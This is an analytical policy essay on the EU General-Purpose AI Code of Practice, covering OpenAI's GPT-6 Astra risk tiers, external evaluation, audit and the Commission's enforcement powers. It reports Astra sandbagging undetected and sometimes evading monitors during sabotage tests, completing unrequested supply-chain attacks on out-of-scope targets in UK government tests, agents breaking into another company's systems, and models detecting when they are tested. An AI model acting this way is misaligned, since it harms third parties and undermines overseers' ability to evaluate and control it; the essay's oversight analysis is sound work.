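OpenAI has also documented much of its analysis of the cyber risk. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September the company had concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently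 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

We can safely infer that Astra also belongs in Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework, since the definitions of Tier 3 and Critical are nearly identical. Tier 3 is the top of OpenAI's cyber scale, but the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have needed to add a fourth tier to comply. It may have done so in the full Framework that it gives the AI Office.

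Loss of control is harder to assign to a tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. The overview does not assign Astra a tier on OpenAI's loss-of-control scale, where Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably", but the gap is small enough for the safety margin to matter.

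Most of the evidence for the safeguards comes from OpenAI's own tests. In a set of jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task, and it encrypted the saved versions of the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The Code recommends this kind of staged access.

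OpenAI then judged that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It is not clear from its announcements whether it made a separate decision under the Code or relied on this one. The Code's rule on acceptable risk also covers development, so it calls for steps like the two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training that summer. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's caution to the Hugging Face incident and the early findings on Astra, so the pause is poor evidence of the Code's influence.

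If OpenAI offered Astra in the EU from 3 September, its Model Report was due that day, or by 24 September if the AI Office accepted an interim version. The nearest public equivalent is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That warning also applies to the clean result in the Hugging Face simulation.

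### What signing gains, and who refused

The Code is not legally binding, so a signatory that misses one of its steps breaks the law only if that lapse also breaches a duty in the Act. Signing helps companies because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than other companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

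The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the Code's force by crediting signatories with the presumption, which would leave the Commission to prove non-compliance.

A company that doesn't sign the Code avoids its particular deadlines and report format but, according to the European Commission, must show compliance by other means. In its brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI governance research group GovAI expects the Code to become the benchmark for these companies too. That seems likely, because an official who has to judge an unfamiliar method will naturally compare it with the one the Commission has already accepted. Refusing to sign may therefore save a company little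 work.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably make no systemic-risk models, so the safety chapter has little effect on them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The total understates this gap, given how good Chinese open-weight models have become.

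Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has the same duties under Article 55. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. This gives it the same commitments on frontier AI risk as a full signatory, but it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. In a statement reproduced in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the Code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach.

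### Developers draw their own lines

The Code doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, chooses the safeguards for each tier, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Commercial competition gives developers a reason to judge their own risks leniently. A developer can set its top tier so high that no model reaches it for years, or decide that its safeguards suffice when one does. Reaching the top tier need not stop a release. Astra reached the top of OpenAI's published cyber scale and was on sale within days of the announcement, although OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards first, so this doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

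Defenders of the Code can reply that a limit fixed in 2025 might have been useless for the models of 2026. The Code also requires developers to set their limits using measurable tiers, justify them, and show the AI Office their full reasoning. The AI Office sees every signatory's Framework, so it can ask why one company accepts a biological risk that its rivals treat as intolerable. Because Article 55 applies whatever a company's Framework contains, the Commission can reject a poor justification.

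I think this reply works as a defence of the Code's design, but it relies heavily on the officials who read the reports. If they don't challenge weak tiers, the companies are in effect still regulating themselves, and the Code has only added paperwork. OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation would be a good first thing for them to challenge. The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks, but the OpenAI document has none for this one and describes the company's approach as exploratory.

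A company can change the limits it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on severe risks. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor, a news outlet, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead.

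The Code makes no such exception. Anthropic has signed it, and a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. On paper, this commitment still binds Anthropic where its own policy no longer does. Anthropic could rewrite that policy as it liked, but if it loosens its Framework under the Code, it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with an explanation of what changed and why.

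Anthropic would still have some discretion, because it writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It might argue that a new model adds little risk if a competitor already sells one with the same dangerous abilities. This argument has some basis, since the Code allows developers to consider other models on the market. But it applies only to abilities that are already available elsewhere. It can't justify releasing a dangerous ability before anyone else just because a rival is close behind, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

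Anthropic could presumably also withdraw its signature, since the Code is voluntary. Article 55 would still require it to mitigate systemic risks, but would not explicitly require it to stop. The Code requires more of Anthropic than its current policy does, though a determined company could avoid the Code's requirements.

### Has the Code changed what developers do?

Two days after the Code's publication, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that it would push developers towards measurably safer practices. The evidence for this is thin so far, partly because developers had already adopted some of those practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies already did or promised. The study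 provides a baseline from before the final text and does not measure compliance. Companies that match the Code today may already have matched much of it at the time of the study.

The number of companies with a safety framework has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve in November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year. The Code may have contributed to this growth, but an earlier commitment may also explain it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code was final, to publish such policies.

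The dates of individual frameworks also don't show whether the Code influenced them. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), published in November by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares leading developers' policies with the Code's measures. The frameworks it covers include one that xAI issued on 20 August 2025, three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter, and a new version from Google DeepMind in September. Those dates are consistent with influence, but Meta also updated its framework four days after the Code came out, and then refused to sign. The policies from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same comparison predate the Code.

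The existence of a framework is also weak evidence of its quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The researchers found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. They did not score the frameworks against the Code, so a low score does not mean that a company breached it. But the Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and the typical company's framework fell far short of its competitors' combined best practice.

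One later study directly compares signatories with other companies, though on transparency rather than safety. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, assessed 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' mean score was 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. They were clearly better at documenting how people may use and deploy a model (63.0 per cent against 46.8) but worse on training data (45.1 against 51.2) and on computing and energy (5.6 against 16.7). The comparison gives no sign that signing had a large effect, but it can't isolate that effect because the other group probably contained more open-weight models, whose developers have to publish more anyway.

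The clearest change I can find is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote partly to meet the Code. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, the new framework covered harmful manipulation, most likely because of the Code. But it sets no tiers for this risk, so OpenAI has not said publicly what level of it would stop a release. A stronger test of the Code's effect would repeat the comparison that Stelling and Yang's team made, using the same companies and the final Code, and check whether any release decisions changed as well as documents.

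### What could replace the Code

Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Code is a stopgap until European standards take effect. Companies that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, which would give them more certainty, but it is less clear that safety would improve. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, whereas a standard that listed particular tests could be out of date within a year, and a company that ran those tests would still be presumed to comply. However, a good standard could define common risk tiers, which would answer much of the objection that companies set their own.

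A revised Code could do the same, probably faster. Astra suggests adding a rule for what a developer must do when a model reaches the top of its scale. But signing is voluntary, and every stricter rule gives companies another reason to join Meta outside the Code, where the AI Office would have to assess each company's methods individually.

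## Outside evaluation and audit of models

Under the Code of Practice, a developer tests its own model and judges the results against limits it set itself. An outsider can check this work by retesting the model or by examining the company, but the two methods provide different information.

OpenAI ran its own test of how well GPT-6 Astra could attack a browser engine. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies models' biological abilities, examined the model before release as an external evaluator. An audit would have checked whether OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, as it announced, or whether the board of its Irish subsidiary oversaw the risks, as the company's framework provides. An auditor could answer both questions without running the model, but an external evaluator might not learn either answer even after months of testing.

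People often confuse evaluation with audit. An evaluator can find a dangerous ability that the company missed, but it usually takes an auditor to find that the company knew of the ability and broke its own rules by releasing the model anyway. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary document at the White House in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that pledge by working with either one.

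| Check | What it can establish | The Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | What the model can do and how it behaves | Required | Required |
| External evaluation | Whether an independent tester finds the same, or something worse | Not expressly required | Required, with two exceptions |
| Audit of the company | Whether the company did what the rules and its own policy require | Not required | Internal assurance required, external assurance "as appropriate" |

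NPR fairly describes the Act as recommending outside evaluation without requiring it, but the Code's signatories have promised more. Meta, which refused to sign, could in principle test its models entirely by itself, but it would have to defend that choice. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Commission could argue that this now includes outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* already links the use of such evaluators to the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

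The Code requires much less auditing. Someone must assure the board, or another independent body, that the company's risk management is adequate, but that person can be the company's own head of internal audit. The company's yearly review of its Framework must also cover whether the company followed it and list any departures. The company needs outside security reviews only if it judges its own expertise inadequate. Illinois, by contrast, provides for annual audits.

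Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, observe that internal assurance has attracted little attention compared with external evaluations and safety frameworks. The European Commission has started to address this in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, which draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret this part of the Code and offers companies a checklist. The checklist may improve internal audit, but it doesn't bring in outside auditors.

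### When the Code requires an external evaluator

An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests, as part of the full assessment before release.

A signatory can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The same comparison can exempt it from updating its Model Report every six months. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Small gains in capability don't disqualify a model if they add no material risk. This wording might let a developer release a long series of small updates without outside tests, justifying each by comparison with the one before. If the comparison model later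 turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and notified suitable candidates promptly. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its Model Report. The AI Office should read these justifications closely, since a company can easily fail to find an evaluator by offering poor terms.

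Smaller firms have no exemption from external evaluation. They may contact the AI Office, which may offer support or resources.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to access. To count as independent, it must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

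### Access, time and staff

Developers must give external evaluators the same kinds of resources that the Code requires them to give their own testing teams. These include, as appropriate, access to the activations inside the network, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing only the public version may show that the model refuses to help build a weapon but not whether it could.

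The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. The developer must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find faults that make the model look weaker than it is. It must ensure the testing team has enough staff, though it can rely on an external evaluator's assurance of this.

A developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. Without this rule, the developer could train the next version on the test questions. The developer must explain in its Model Report why it chose its evaluators and what access they received, and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. Alternatively, it can have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly about their access and resources, which would make it harder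 for the developer to present a hurried test as thorough.

Outside testing should continue after release. The signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

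These provisions are detailed, but their effect depends heavily on how "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and they propose three levels of access to define it more precisely. Without a clearer definition, a company could call ordinary access to its public interface appropriate for almost any test.

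### How the rule changed during drafting

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, named the AI Office as a possible tester. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, signatories would have ensured "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The wording was broad enough that a company and its regulator could easily have disagreed about what was sufficient.

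A later draft called for developers to give evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and largely unrestricted access. Industry objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality conditions.

The final Code still calls for evaluators to get time, computing power and engineering help, and it now specifies a number of days. Developers gained confidentiality rules, discretion over what access is appropriate, and clear grounds for not using outside testers. This rule no longer lists the AI Office as a tester. The Office can still evaluate models under the European Commission's powers in Article 92, but for an ordinary release it will read results from evaluators the developer chose. The quality of those evaluators therefore matters much more than it would have under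 the first draft.

### Scoring the evaluators

In response, the AI Office is working on a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts took part from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected for their experience in evaluating models or their published work on AI governance. The proposal covers evaluators that developers engage under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) left out the Scientific Panel and the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

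The AI Office wants evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, and the skills to assess systemic risk. It also wants them to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants received the proposal positively but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. According to the European Commission, the report sets out the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

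Financial independence caused difficulty because an evaluator paid by a developer has some financial interest in being hired again. But a rule against all payment would leave few professional evaluators. Unpaid work also creates ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed other incentives to stay on good terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and doesn't have to pay for all the computing power it uses. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

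A scoring system, unlike a pass-or-fail test, can take such ties into account without disqualifying every evaluator that has them. But it would need a minimum score for each criterion. If the AI Office only added the scores together, a highly skilled evaluator that got most of its income from one developer could outrank a competent one with no ties. The system would also need a consequence for low scores. For example, the AI Office could give a poorly rated evaluator's findings little weight in the Model Report, so that a developer would gain little by choosing it.

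The Commission also sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations with its requests for information in late August 2026, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told TVN24. She said that evaluating the models was becoming harder and required great expertise and enough time. Arab 48 reported that the guidance covers how much time companies should allow. Neither outlet gives the recommended number of days, so it isn't clear whether the Commission kept to the Code's 20 days or recommended more.

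### Four working days with Astra

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. One disclosure concerns Astra. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it then received only four business days (six calendar days). AEF-1, like the Code, treats about 20 business days as the normal minimum.

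This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, which gives the 20 days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. OpenAI could argue that SecureBio used established methods, or that other testers covered the rest. But a fifth of the normal time hardly seems adequate when the evaluator had to drop part of its work to fit even a slightly longer period.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Fourteen days include ten working days, half the Code's figure of 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power and called for legal mandates that also specify how extensive the evaluations must be. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose access, while the company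 can still release the model.

The public often learns little about how outsiders tested a model. Developers usually mention evaluation results in a "system card", the report that accompanies a release, but may give few details of how the testers reached them. Some evaluators publish their own reports in full, which is more useful because readers can see what the evaluator did not have time to test.

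Better access can produce very different findings. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the real target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

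OpenAI's own simulation of the Hugging Face incident had produced the opposite result, with Astra, unlike Sol, never trying to reach off-limits targets. The two experiments used different scenarios, and OpenAI counted attempts while the institute counted completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it begins, so the results can both be correct. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than Sol to try to reach off-limits targets. The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began the release.

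### What a test can establish

A test that reveals a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but a test that finds none is weaker evidence that the model has none, because the tasks may have been too easy, too few or badly chosen. All of these problems are worse with the newest models.

Many tests are now too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Such a result can't distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do two weeks. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same limitation.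 This is a problem for the Code, which requires measurable risk tiers. If a developer sets its top tier above the hardest available test, nobody can tell when a model reaches that tier.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every thousand long tasks. An evaluator that runs 500 such tasks has a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing the behaviour. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs. At two hours per run, with 50 running at the same time, these would take five days around the clock, not counting the time needed to design the tests and read the results. An evaluator with six calendar days could barely do it. Customers might give the model a million such tasks, and the behaviour would then occur about a thousand times.

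That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in ordinary use, which may not be true if it can recognise a test. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, and OpenAI found that Astra can do this. The Code requires developers to use evaluation methods that minimise such deception, but they are limited to the methods that exist.

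When a model detects that it is being tested, this affects findings about its behaviour more than findings about its ability. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test is able to write one, whether or not it detected the test. But a model that attacks a simulated company might have treated the exercise as a game, and one that behaves perfectly might have detected that it was being watched. Evaluators can look for clues in the chain of thought, which sometimes includes comments that the task looks artificial. They lose those clues if the reasoning becomes less readable or no longer reflects what the model is doing. The Code gives reduced readability as an example of what a Model Report should disclose. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

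Testing the whole product is also difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. Testers who examine a single agent may miss how a group of agents behaves.

Evaluation is still useful despite these limits. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce considers the results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of human control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals, but he has warned that results may be weak evidence of behaviour outside the specific test settings. A clean result can reasonably support a limited release with close monitoring, but it is a poor reason to remove other safeguards.

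### How much rests on the developer's word

In November 2026, three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, compute use and evaluation results.

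The system relies largely on developers' own assessments. The developer estimates its model's training compute, which determines whether the safety duties apply. It chooses the tests and reports the scores. It judges whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to avoid external evaluation, and whether it searched hard enough for an evaluator. The AI Office can question any of these statements, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

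Developers must already attach random samples from their evaluations to the Model Report, and outside evaluators may contradict the developers. The Commission has also launched a tool that lets employees report breaches confidentially, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A company that lies risks exposure by its own staff. These checks work better against false reports than against a developer that truthfully reports the results of an easy test.

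Verifying compute would be fairly straightforward where records are available. Suppose a company declares that it used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, to train a model on 10,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, training should have taken about 26 days. If data-centre records show that the chips were busy for 40 days, they could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The records wouldn't prove that the declaration was false, because the company might have used the extra two weeks for unrelated experiments, but the AI Office could ask the company to account for that time.

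To verify evaluation results, the AI Office or a contractor would have to repeat some, but not all, of the tests. If it repeated one in ten reported evaluations at random, a developer that had misreported five would have a 41 per cent chance of having at least one of them selected. The developer would need to hand over its test materials and settings, and the repeated test would have to be precise enough to distinguish a false score from ordinary variation.

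### Why regulators rely on developers

Developers know best which tools and instructions bring out a model's abilities, and an outsider without that knowledge may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, therefore treats outside assessment as a supplement in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It says such assessments can, "in appropriate contexts", confirm a developer's claims, add methodological independence and contribute missing expertise.

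Secrecy is a more serious objection, though it is a much stronger reason to control outside access carefully than to refuse it. Each person with access to a model's internals gives thieves another possible way to steal it, and detailed results on biological weapons could themselves be dangerous. But evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, without taking the model away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need more than "black-box" access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs, and set out safeguards for remote testing that protect both sides.

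There are also few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with the necessary expertise have usually had contact with the AI companies during their careers. Stricter independence rules would therefore worsen the shortage, at least for a while.

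The severity of the shortage depends on how many models need outside tests. If ten companies each released three models a year that had to be tested for all four compulsory risks, evaluators would have to complete 120 assessments a year. At 20 business days each, these would occupy about 11 teams full-time. A few dozen organisations could manage that if the work were spread evenly, but releases cluster, and a biology team can't test hacking. The work could also grow quickly: in a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's text of the safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Shared methods could help a little, because governments that trust the same methods have less reason to repeat each other's tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation whose members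 include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, has published best practices for third-party evaluators.

The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models. AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people, though some may not test models. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported a safety unit of 100.

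These are good reasons for developers to keep doing most of the testing, but not for leaving the results unchecked. The letter's proposal doesn't require the EU to replace the companies' laboratories. Random checks would suit a small regulator well, because a company that can't predict which tests the AI Office will repeat has to take care with all of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, with employee-like access to unreleased models, staff and documents. On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, NPR more cautiously described him as interested in a similar arrangement.

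Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which NPR describes as the field's first of this kind. Accenture also does business with another part of Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools by companies. Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it might meet the Code's test of financial independence. But it would still profit if the products whose safety it assesses succeed. The companies' press releases did not address this conflict. The case suggests that the AI Office should count an evaluator's other business with the developer in its scores, as well as the fee for the evaluation.

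Embedded evaluators would not have to squeeze their tests into the last days before release. They could study a model while it is still in training and return to a suspicious result weeks later. With access to incident records and internal messages, they could also check whether the company follows its own Framework, which would bring evaluation much closer to an audit. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may start to see its problems as the staff do.

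The AI Office plans an online workshop on these arrangements in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks which internal models and records evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and who should grade their qualifications. It also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which would limit evaluators' attachment to the company.

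The notice's hardest questions concern publication. It asks when a company may delay or remove parts of a report, and whether the report should disclose omissions and say if they affect the conclusions. Without rules on this, a company could give an evaluator excellent access and then keep the worst findings confidential. The evaluator should at least be free to tell the AI Office what the company removed and which requests for access it refused.

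## The Commission's powers to inspect, restrict and fine, and their first use

A developer's own tests, the evaluators it chooses and the inspectors it invites all depend partly on what the developer is willing to show. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand more than developers volunteer and to act on what it finds. By late November, the only formal power it was publicly known to have used against model providers was the request for information, the mildest of its powers.

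In the year before August, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss with a provider how it assesses and limits its models' risks. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says the Office will continue and may intensify them. The Office keeps the formal powers for cases in which the dialogues are not enough.

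### From a question to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The later articles set out what it can do.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 89 and 90 | Check compliance, and receive complaints from companies that build on a model and alerts from the Scientific Panel | None for its own monitoring |
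| Request for information | 91 | Demand the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to test it | The information it received was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | Tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
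| Fine | 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can skip steps. It can fine a provider for ignoring a request even if the Commission hasn't tested the model. If it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel, it can go straight to an evaluation. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures.

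Article 93 makes evaluation particularly important for safety. The Commission can tell a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation without evaluating its model first. But it can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office is alarmed by a Model Report, it must therefore test the model before it can order a stronger safeguard, and testing takes people and time.

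Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A restriction might limit who can use the model, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches customers who already have it. Read literally, the article makes the harshest measures easier to order than a moderate one. A court would probably still expect comparable evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" all these measures, but it can fine a provider that doesn't carry them out.

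Many cases may end earlier, through a structured dialogue in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. If a case continues, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product surveillance. They normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can act sooner in an emergency.

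Some outsiders have a larger role than others in starting a case. Companies that build on a general-purpose AI model can report breaches by its provider, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The public complaint tool, described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), covers only AI systems. A university researcher who discovers that a model can help make a weapon therefore has no formal right to complain about the model's provider, though she can still write to the AI Office or to a member of the panel.

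### What a fine could cost

The Commission can fine model providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 7 per cent maximum given in some news reports applies instead to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. A fine of three per cent would be about $12.1 billion, or eleven days' revenue, if the Commission may count the whole group's turnover. The turnover of a European subsidiary, such as OpenAI's in Ireland, may be much smaller. The Commission would probably argue for counting the whole group, as it does in competition cases, but no court has decided the question under the AI Act.

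The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. In theory, a start-up with turnover of €50 million could have to pay 30 per cent of it.

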